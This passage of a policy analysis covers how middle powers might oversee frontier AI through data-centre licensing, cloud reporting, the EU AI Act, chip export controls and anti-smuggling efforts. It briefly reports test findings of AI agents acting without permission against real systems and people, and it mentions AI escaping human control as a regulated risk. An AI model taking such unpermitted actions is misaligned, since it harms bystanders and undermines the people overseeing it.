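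Nkom, Norway's communications regulator, can order an independent security audit at the operator's expense when ordinary supervision leaves security questions unanswered. In a crisis, it can also order operators to run their services with staff and technical systems located in Norway, which would help if the administrators normally worked abroad. British ministers have been more cautious about powers aimed at AI itself. Mondaq reports that they resisted a "kill switch" amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, an opposition peer, which would have let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone weaponised it. In October 2026 they tabled their own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents occur. The government would learn about some uses of AI this way, but only after an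 incident.

| Duty | Example | Status in late 2026 | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Norway, from 0.5 MW | In force since January 2025 | Location, contracted power, type of service |
| Energy reporting | EU, from 500 kW | In force since 2024 | Electricity, water and heat |
| Customer records | Norway | In force since July 2026 | Contact details and equipment location for a specified customer |
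| Security duties | UK, from 1 or 10 MW | Bill before Parliament on 24 November | Security measures and serious incidents |
| Operating licence | Singapore, from 3 or 10 MW | Passed in October, detailed rules pending | Security plans, incidents and energy efficiency |
| Licence based on purpose | Norway | Planned | What the site is for, possibly including AI |
| Report of a large training run | None of these laws | Not required | That a run took place, how large it was and who ran it |

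### Conditions on planning and grid permits

A government has the most influence over a data centre before the site has electricity. On 9 November 2026, Norway's grid operator, Statnett, stopped reserving connections for new data centres until the government has a licensing scheme. The Straits Times' *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom* (2026) reports that the scheme will favour sites serving defence, health and other critical services, and will restrict land and electricity for global cloud companies. TechRadar's *We want data centers in Norway, but we can’t have all types* reports that connected data centres account for about 800 megawatts, that another 4.2 gigawatts is reserved, and that the pause should last until at least August 2027.

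To run such a scheme, officials will have to ask what each site is for. That could make it the first Norwegian rule to separate AI work from other computing, although the government's motive is to save electricity. Qazinform's *Norway moves to license data centers as AI demand strains power grid* reports that the minister also wants to cover existing data centres, which would go well beyond the grid powers Norway adopted in July. Those powers let the government move a customer up the connection queue for national security, even if another customer loses a reservation. As CMS explains, they do not let it take away capacity a connected customer is already using. If Norway wants to attach reporting duties to grid access, it should do so while a developer is still waiting for power.

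Britain's voluntary Data Centre Covenant, published in October 2026, offers "strategic" projects help connecting to the grid sooner if they pass tests on matters such as environmental standards and local skills. Britain could add a promise to report large training runs to the covenant without passing a new law. The EU could try something similar in its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which, according to Legal 500's *Data Centres* (2026), would create zones where permits take no more than twelve months. The proposal dates from June 2026 and still needs approval from the Council and the European Parliament.

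The usual objection is that strict hosts will lose investment to neighbours, and members of Singapore's parliament raised it in October. The objection seems weak when the requirement is a reporting form, because governments already impose more expensive conditions. In May 2026, Norway's parliament voted to make data centres reuse surplus heat wherever a cost-benefit analysis supports it. Legal 500's *Requirements For Data Centres' Use Of Surplus Heat* (2026) notes that the pipes and heat exchangers can be costly and that the duty, once in force, will also apply to major upgrades. But some developers may care more about secrecy than money, and a neighbouring country with spare power and no reporting requirement would still attract them.

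### Cloud providers as record-keepers and enforcers

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed another way to find out about training runs, in which companies that rent out compute would act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. These providers would keep records of large customers, verify some of what those customers told regulators, secure the systems they host and cut off customers who broke the rules. The proposal borrowed from rules that require banks to know their customers and report suspicious transactions. The idea already had some official support. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department had proposed requiring American cloud companies to check their customers and report training runs.

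A host state could require cloud providers to report any customer that used more than about seven million H100-hours in a year, adjusted for newer chips. That is roughly the chip time needed to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Providers already have much of the information because they bill by chip and by hour, and they would not have to read the customer's code or data.

A count of chip-hours would also catch companies that only run models for users, which is called inference. To tell training from inference, the provider could look at how the chips are used. A large training run keeps thousands of linked chips busy together for weeks, whereas inference usually runs on many small groups of chips whose load rises and falls with demand. This distinction is becoming less clear because part of training now involves models generating answers and learning from the results. Reports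 based on usage patterns should therefore lead to questions for the customer, but would be poor grounds for a penalty on their own.

Enforcement is technically simpler when a regulator can order a compute provider to suspend a customer's account. But Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, where the provider is also the company under scrutiny. A developer can also split its work among several providers so that each sees too little to file a report, and the regulator would have to combine their records to detect this. A foreign provider might also face conflicting orders from its home government.

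So far, the United States has adopted the customer checks more than the host countries have. Its November 2026 rule on remote access uses them to enforce chip controls. A host could require copies of the same checks for sites on its territory. It would then not have to design its own system, but it would still need its own requirement to report training.

### How the EU reaches models trained abroad

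The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or where it trained the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

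The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. A developer outside the EU generally needs a representative inside it. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, so a rule about sales in Europe can affect security at data centres in other countries, such as the United States.

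The Commission relies heavily on developers to report how much compute they used, since most of these training runs happen outside the EU. It can demand documents and check whether the arithmetic is plausible, but it has no electricity or customs records for an American site. A country that collected chip-hour data from its own data centres could check a developer's figure for runs there.

The detailed instructions are in a code of practice that the Commission published in 2025. Its safety chapter covers risks including major accidents, AI systems that escape human control, and models that might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Schwab and colleagues point out that following the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance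 that following an official harmonised standard would, and no such standard exists yet for these models. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act, but the Commission has to judge its methods against the Act's much vaguer wording.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

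At the beginning of December 2026, these powers were four months old, too new for a finished case. The Commission's first formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, another of its technology laws, took about two years to produce a fine against the social network X. At that speed, an AI company investigated in autumn 2026 would hear the result in late 2028, when several newer generations of its models would probably be on sale. In the meantime, enforcement will depend mostly on document requests and private negotiation, and the threat of a fine is useful mainly for making those requests hard to ignore.

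### Binding law in twenty jurisdictions

The EU is unusual among middle powers in having such duties. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for rules on general-purpose AI. They looked at four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions addressed at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

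South Korea comes closest, with an AI law that requires AI businesses, including developers, to assess and manage risks. A company can do much of a risk assessment on paper by working out what could go wrong, whereas an evaluation measures what the model actually does. South Korea and the EU are also the only jurisdictions in the sample whose definitions use a capability trigger such as training compute. Fifteen others define the models by a written description, the kind of content they produce, or both, and three have no definition.

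Other binding rules on risk assessment apply to users or distributors of AI. An Australian online safety standard covers suppliers of internet services. One Brazilian resolution sets rules for how courts assess their own use of AI, and another covers people who distribute synthetic material in election campaigns. In each case, an authority extended rules to a group it already supervised, which did not include developers in California. Bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would impose duties on AI providers, but none had passed by the end of July.

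Public authorities bear 46 per cent of the duties to assess systemic risk, but none of those duties applies specifically before a model's release. Fewer than a quarter of all risk-assessment provisions require anyone to share the result with a named authority. Almost no body that evaluates models has the power to act on what it finds, so a testing institute that discovers a dangerous capability may have to rely on the developer's goodwill.

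The 22 per cent figure should be read with caution because Schwab and colleagues generally count one provision for each relevant section of a document. A government that publishes a lot of advice can therefore lower the percentage without weakening any law. The four areas also draw heavily on the EU AI Act, which, as the researchers acknowledge, helps explain why the EU covers them best. They examined only what the documents require, so the results don't show whether companies comply. The absence of evaluation duties outside the EU is a firmer finding because it does not depend on how many sections a document has.

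### Do EU rules change models or paperwork?

If developers adapt their models to EU rules and sell the same models everywhere, other countries benefit without passing laws of their own. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether this happens. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can comply with AI rules separately in each market. The EU's data protection law spread abroad because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and they had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra documents. Maintaining two sets of paperwork costs little compared with building the model.

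Iradukunda argued in 2025 that signatories would treat the EU code as their worldwide minimum, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for every market would be expensive. Christoph accepts this only for frontier models, where reducing a risk may mean changing the model, and only if the EU specifies what it wants early enough. Since the code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, the two disagree less about these models than their general conclusions suggest.

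Whether a country's rules change what a developer does elsewhere depends on the duty. A training-data summary is paperwork. Security for the model file works only if it is worldwide. An evaluation produces one result for the same model in all markets, though a developer can act on that result differently in each country. Measures to reduce risk can apply worldwide or locally. Removing dangerous material from the training data changes every copy of the model, but a filter that blocks dangerous questions can be limited to European users. A developer can also avoid choosing between worldwide and local changes by keeping a model out of the market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU.

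Iradukunda therefore seems right about security and testing, and Christoph about most of the documentation. It is still unclear who is right about filters, but evidence that a developer runs weaker filters outside Europe on an otherwise identical model would strongly support Christoph's view.

Once a developer has written a safety report or incident notice for the EU, sending a copy to a smaller country such as Kenya or Chile costs very little. Either country could require the copy from any developer that sells to its public services, and the developer would have less reason to leave than if it faced a new test. The regulator would learn what the developer already knows, but would gain no power over the model.

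### Should middle powers regulate deployment instead?

Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to constrain how companies build frontier models and instead govern how people and companies deploy AI. As Schwab and colleagues describe his argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. The EU's earlier technology rules spread abroad while few politicians were paying attention, but AI now gets more political attention. International agreements also can't bind a US government that sees control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. He considers middle-power rules on frontier development marginal at best and now counterproductive.

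There is a good practical case for regulating how domestic organisations use AI. A country has authority over its own hospitals, banks and government departments, and can tell them which AI systems they may use and for what. It does not need to know how many FLOP went into training those systems, and an American developer has less reason to object to a rule that applies to a local bank. Outside the EU and South Korea, most binding law in the sample already works this way.

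Schwab and colleagues reply that the published record has been too thin to show whether Leicht is right about what domestic law can do. Existing trackers list which AI laws a country has, but not what each one requires and of whom. Schwab and colleagues also argue that duties on developers and duties on deployers cannot easily replace each other. For example, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. A country can punish people who make such images, but only after the harm has happened. In their data, rules that ban uses outnumber rules that ban capabilities by nearly four to one, so most enforcement also has to wait until after the harm.

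Deployment rules also don't cover what happens before release. Schwab and colleagues cite July 2026 accounts from the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A rule on how banks or hospitals use AI would not have applied, because no customer was using the models.

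Leicht's advice suits a country with a small market and few data centres, which can enforce rules on its own institutions and very little else. It is less convincing for the EU, where developers with substantial revenue at stake have signed up to model-level duties, or for a host such as Norway, which could ask about training runs through its existing register. Those governments can also regulate deployment. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to ban. A sensible first step would be to give existing evaluation bodies the power to demand information and act on their findings.

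## What leverage comes from making chips and chipmaking equipment?

Domestic law gives a government power over data centres on its territory and products on its market. A few middle powers can also act earlier in the supply chain, because their companies perform steps in chip production that few others can. A step is a chokepoint if nobody could quickly replace the company that performs it. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports from such companies several times since 2019, mostly against China and mostly because the United States asked. It is much less clear that they could use their chokepoints to win concessions from the United States.

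### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, usually from an American company such as Nvidia. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. A lithography machine shines patterned light onto a wafer that another machine has coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines etch away material or add new layers, and the factory repeats the cycle dozens of times. A packaging plant then joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and other companies build the result into servers.

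ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines depends on the German company Zeiss, the only maker of their mirrors. ASML also makes most of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon make most of the rest. Japanese chemical companies produce most of the world's photoresist, and Tokyo Electron dominates the market for the machines that apply it. TSMC does much of the chip packaging as well as the fabrication. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have only one large competitor in high-bandwidth memory, the American company Micron.

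Estimates of how long it would take to replace these suppliers are partly guesswork. The best evidence comes from China, which has strong reasons to try. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, still makes AI processors on DUV machines, and that only about 40 per cent of chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80 per cent. Chinese suppliers' share of all chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. At that pace it would reach half in the mid-2030s, though a wider ban would probably speed this up.

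Even TSMC needs years to reproduce its own manufacturing elsewhere. It announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Materials may be easier to replace. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring individual licences for three chipmaking materials sold to South Korea, including photoresist. South Korean chipmakers kept their factories running and found some alternative supplies within months. Japan restored normal trade in 2023.

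| Step | Main suppliers | Share of supply | Evidence on replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All | China has gone about seven years without a substitute |
| EUV optics | Zeiss (Germany) | All | Probably as long as the machine, which cannot work without them |
| DUV lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon (Japan) | ASML makes most | Chinese firms sell over a quarter of all chipmaking tools in China, but few of these machines |
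| Photoresist and the machines that apply it | Tokyo Electron and Japanese chemical companies | Most | South Korea found some other materials within months in 2019; the machines would take longer |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most advanced AI chips | TSMC itself took over four years to open a factory in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Most | Micron could expand, but a new factory takes years |

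### How an export licence works

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The company applies to the government of the country it ships from and states what it is selling, to whom and for what use. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The Dutch government reviews applications case by case, according to TRT World's *Netherlands is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines*, and its licence requirement covers exports to anywhere outside the EU. In principle, the government could refuse a shipment to Taiwan or Arizona as well as one to Shanghai.

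A licence requirement can also cover spare parts, software updates and repairs, so it can affect machines a factory already owns. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Without ASML's maintenance, however, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. A ban on servicing would therefore hurt Chinese chipmakers sooner than a ban on sales, but it might also help a competitor. A pseudonymous lithography veteran told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese firm that could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

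The same delay would weaken a Dutch threat against the United States. If ASML stopped selling to TSMC, the Taiwanese factories would go on making Nvidia's chips with the machines they have. South Korea could disrupt supply much faster by withholding memory chips, because every new AI processor needs them and a shortage would begin as soon as buyers used up their stocks.

### Dutch and Japanese controls since 2019

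The Dutch government stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China in 2019, after lobbying by the first Trump administration. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of American chipmaking tools to China, then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same so that Chinese factories could not switch suppliers. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and in September the Dutch extended their controls to the most advanced DUV machines. Both governments' rules were clearly aimed at China, though neither named it.

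In September 2024 the Dutch government added two of ASML's older DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i, to its export controls. ASML had previously needed American permission to export them, and now it applied to the Dutch government instead. The company expected no financial effect from the change. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* attributes the earlier American control to ASML's dependence on American suppliers. Under Mark Rutte, prime minister until July 2024, the Netherlands had sometimes departed from US policy, but only on maintenance and repairs in China. The Dutch government could now issue the licences, but it had little practical freedom to approve a sale that the US opposed.

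This gradual tightening gave Chinese companies time to stock up. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, and by one estimate they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The ban on EUV has been more effective. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits further with the tools they have. The supplier states have thus made a difference to who can build frontier AI by helping the United States keep its lead.

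### How Washington controls foreign machines

Export law normally applies to goods that leave a country's own territory. The American foreign direct product rule also covers a product made abroad if American software or technology was used directly to produce either the product or the main equipment in the factory that made it. A related rule covers foreign products that contain American parts, usually when those parts exceed 25 per cent of the product's value. Both rules are examples of extraterritorial jurisdiction, a state's legal claim over conduct outside its territory.

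In 2020, the United States used its foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, although Taiwan's government had not decided to do so. In December 2024, it extended the rule to some foreign chipmaking equipment but exempted countries with their own controls, such as the Netherlands and Japan. A company that ignored the rule could lose access to American parts, technology and customers. This would be ruinous for ASML because it makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

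A supplier state can therefore still refuse sales that Washington would allow, but it can't override an American ban. This also weakens its bargaining position with China. The Dutch government, for example, can't offer more machines in return for secure supplies of minerals, because ASML would need American permission to ship them.

Congress is close to taking away more of this freedom. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (US Congress, 2026) would give the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to list the equipment that China cannot make in sufficient quantity and quality. From the day the bill became law, American diplomats would have 150 days to persuade allies to ban sales of this equipment to China, except to existing factories there that foreign companies own and run. If an ally did not agree, the Commerce Department would take jurisdiction over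 the ally's machines. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, which is probably why Hindustan Times reports that allies would have eight months.

The version that senators introduced in April 2026 covered foreign products with any American content, as well as products containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. ASML could not avoid the controls by removing its American parts, because nearly every modern machine contains chips and nearly every chip factory uses American tools or software. An ally that adopted matching controls could regain the power to decide on licences. If the ally later weakened its controls, the Commerce Department would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days.

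Supporters of the MATCH Act, such as FDD Action in *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026), want to close the gap between American and allied controls. The Dutch government calls the bill's reach unacceptable. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on controls through consultation. It also cites a senior European official who said the White House responded to EU complaints by describing the bill as Congress's own initiative.

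These objections have had little effect so far. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators did soften the servicing ban, perhaps partly because of Dutch lobbying. Companies like ASML could maintain restricted machines in China, but only with the US government's permission.

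### What suppliers get from Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to models. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, counted 25 signatories by August 2026. Later members include the Netherlands, Germany, the EU, India and Norway, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Taiwan has endorsed the initiative without signing.

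The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little. They recognise the importance of cooperating on enforcement to protect sensitive technology, and promise to "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. The text has no deadlines, voting rules or procedure for settling disputes. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* concludes that the declaration does not appear to bind countries as a treaty would.

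Members still expect benefits. In The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026), the Emirati minister Saeed Al Hajeri looks forward to faster American approval of investments and "seats on the table". For India, the change in American attitude may matter most. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), a Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 and rescinded that May would have required licences for India's access to advanced chips.

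The Dutch experience suggests that a seat in Pax Silica gives a supplier little say over export controls. During a visit to Washington in June 2026, Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma announced that the Netherlands would join the alliance and lobbied against the MATCH Act. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) describes the alliance as a forum where the two countries could negotiate over the bill, but less than six months later Congress was preparing to pass it.

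Washington may also want more from members than the declaration requires. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. The draft describes signing as a commitment rather than a subscription, and rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It was probably aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But the wording is broad enough to cover a group that Japan, South Korea and Europe might set up. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

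Ten countries, including Japan and South Korea, agreed to set up working groups when they signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. *Secure Foundations* (Tulsa Today, 2026) lists five proposed groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and another on security. The groups could give suppliers a way to influence policy. But the Netherlands, Germany, the EU and Taiwan did not sign, so the governments responsible for ASML, Zeiss and TSMC had no part in founding the groups.

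### Can a chokepoint buy access to AI?

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

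*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie article, uses this episode to show how much other countries depend on American decisions. It sorts possible futures by how fast frontier AI improves and by how far the best systems are ahead of open or cheap alternatives, which it calls the "frontier premium". Fast progress and a large gap produce "Chokepoint World", where a few companies have systems that nobody can copy and the US government restricts those systems on security grounds. The other three combinations are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

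They suggest that in Chokepoint World, some middle powers may do best to find a place in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. They think such leverage is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. The gap between open models and the best American one seems especially important. A promise of access to the American model isn't worth much if an open one is nearly as good. A very large gap makes the promise very valuable, but it also gives Washington more reason to spend heavily on replacing any foreign supplier that could hold it back.

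Leicht bases his strategy on trade more than on threats. As intelligence gets cheaper, he expects AI's achievements to be limited by bottlenecks such as factories, robots, industrial data and chipmaking equipment. A country that supplies one of these has something to sell to an AI power. He treats AI as a multiplier of industrial capacity. If AI tripled the output of every factory it reached, an ally with ten units of capacity would add thirty to the alliance's total. Washington, in close competition with China, might offer model access, compute and military protection in return.

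Leicht advises governments to buy only enough compute to run essential AI services at home, then invest in an industry that AI will depend on. He thinks they should negotiate early, because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important. The industry would still be useful if AI progress stalled. The main risk is that advanced AI could help the United States build its own factories and remove the bottleneck. Leicht acknowledges this but thinks it could take too long for Washington to rely on.

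In an interview with Reed, he has since proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, which suggests he no longer thinks bottlenecks alone are enough. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that tying European industry to American AI companies would only deepen its dependence. Her objection is persuasive for manufacturers that trade their industrial data for a subscription, but it applies less to ASML, which nobody can yet replace.

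### Would a supplier carry out its threat?

A threat to withhold supplies works only if the other side believes it, and the supplier's own losses make it harder to believe. China provided about 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. ASML's finance chief has warned that a complete ban on servicing machines in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, or nearly €5 billion at 2025 sales. According to 葉, JPMorgan expects the MATCH Act's restrictions to reduce 2028 revenue by about 10 per cent. The Dutch government considers losses of this size a serious national problem. Most of ASML's other sales go to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so cutting off American chipmakers and the foundries that serve them would cost several times as much.

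Washington could also retaliate. Brookings expects that even a cautiously framed effort by middle powers to build their own capacity could bring licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors or pressure through security relationships. Taiwan needs American weapons to deter a Chinese attack, and South Korea and Japan host American troops. Their governments are very unlikely to risk this protection over access to a chatbot, though they might take more risks if AI became essential to their defence. The Netherlands is a little freer to act, but it also relies on NATO.

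Retaliation would also take effect faster than the original threat. The June order interrupted access to two frontier models almost immediately, whereas stopping sales of lithography machines might take years to reduce the supply of American AI chips. South Korea could apply pressure sooner by restricting memory chip sales, but SK Hynix and Samsung would have to give up some of their best customers, and Micron would have a strong incentive to expand.

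Brookings concludes that middle powers should not use these positions to apply pressure. That seems right for a total cut-off. Smaller moves are more believable because they do less harm to the country making them and its government can reverse them. The Dutch could delay a new restriction on China, or agree to it only in return for something. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes "delay and hedging" as a way for technically capable countries to keep their options open between the two powers. The MATCH Act is designed to make this much harder, since an ally's refusal would no longer stop the controls after 150 days, or 240 at most.

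### What happened when the Dutch confronted China

The Nexperia case shows how quickly a dispute over chips can escalate. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. In late September 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites serious governance failings that threatened the country's ability to keep important technology. A Dutch court soon suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put Wingtech's shares under independent management.

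China responded in October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers in several countries ran low on chips, and the Associated Press (2025) reported that Honda had to close a factory in Mexico. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, about seven weeks after issuing it. In a statement from the Government of the Netherlands (2025), he called the suspension a constructive step and China's measures to restore chip supplies a show of goodwill. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thinks pressure from the car industry may have contributed to his decision.

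The dispute continued after the suspension. Wingtech's shares stayed under independent management, and in May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia for about 8 billion yuan (more than €1 billion). A court in Dongguan then froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries (IO+, *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings*, 2026). In November, a Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the order has no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

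Nexperia's Chinese business has stopped taking instructions from the Netherlands. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reports that the Chinese business has been approving Chinese suppliers of the wafers it once received from Europe. Within about a year, the two halves of the company had started to become separate businesses.

This case differs from a confrontation over AI chips in several ways. The Dutch had taken control of a company instead of restricting exports, their opponent was China, and the chips involved are much easier to copy than an EUV machine. Still, the Dutch government could not keep the factories in China shipping even though it had legal control of the headquarters, and carmakers that had no part in the dispute suffered within weeks. A country considering a similar threat against the United States should expect complaints from its own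 companies and allies, probably before the United States had any shortage.

### What suppliers could ask for

If the MATCH Act becomes law at the end of December 2026, its 150-day negotiation period will run until about the end of May 2027, or late August if officials extend it. The Dutch and Japanese governments will still have something to offer during that period. In the bill, Congress describes a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives as the most sustainable way to align controls, and asks officials to report on possible incentives. Dutch cooperation would also make enforcement easier, because the Netherlands can inspect ASML's shipments and records directly.

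Chatham House advises countries with a specialised industry to use it to bargain for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. A Dutch deal might include a minimum notice period before any cut-off of AI services, so that a hospital or ministry had time to switch. The Netherlands and Japan could also ask for a formal right to be consulted before the next round of controls. Washington could grant these requests without giving up much. A written promise would be firmer than anything in Pax Silica, although a later administration could still break it.

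The Netherlands would find it harder to use export licences for chipmaking machines to gain a say in how AI development is overseen. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which uses them to make chips for Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips to cloud companies, which may rent them to the developers that train AI models. A condition on ASML's sale would have to be passed on in every later transaction, and TSMC might not even know who the final user was. The Dutch government could instead ask for information about large training runs as part of a wider agreement with Washington.

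## How can chip-importing countries stop chips being diverted?

To stop diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country that the licence does not allow, the United States needs help from the countries that import AI chips or handle them in transit. An exporter usually knows its first customer, but it knows much less once that customer resells the chips, ships them abroad or turns out to be a front for someone else. American officials can prosecute the exporter and blacklist the buyer, but they can't open a crate in Johor or search an office in Singapore, so they depend on local customs officers, company registries, police and courts. Chinese authorities have little reason to help, because selling export-controlled chips is legal in China.

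### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

The figure combines two estimates. The first starts with allegations from indictments and press investigations, which total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the chips each one handles in a year, which gives about 700,000.

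The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. The black-market estimate is a useful check, but it depends on journalists' rough counts of sellers.

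Two cases account for about 90 per cent of the allegedly diverted compute, and neither had been through a trial when Epoch AI published its report in April 2026. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's estimated range for this case starts at zero because the missing chips may not have gone to China. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with American inspections and hired a law firm to count its chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

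Megaspeed's data centres are largely in Malaysia, so Malaysian officials are better placed than almost anyone to find out what happened to nearly 40 per cent of the alleged total. Smaller flows also pass through the region. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments averaged about $270,000 each ($13.4 million in total), which is small enough to pass for ordinary electronics trade.

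### What the United States demands of importers

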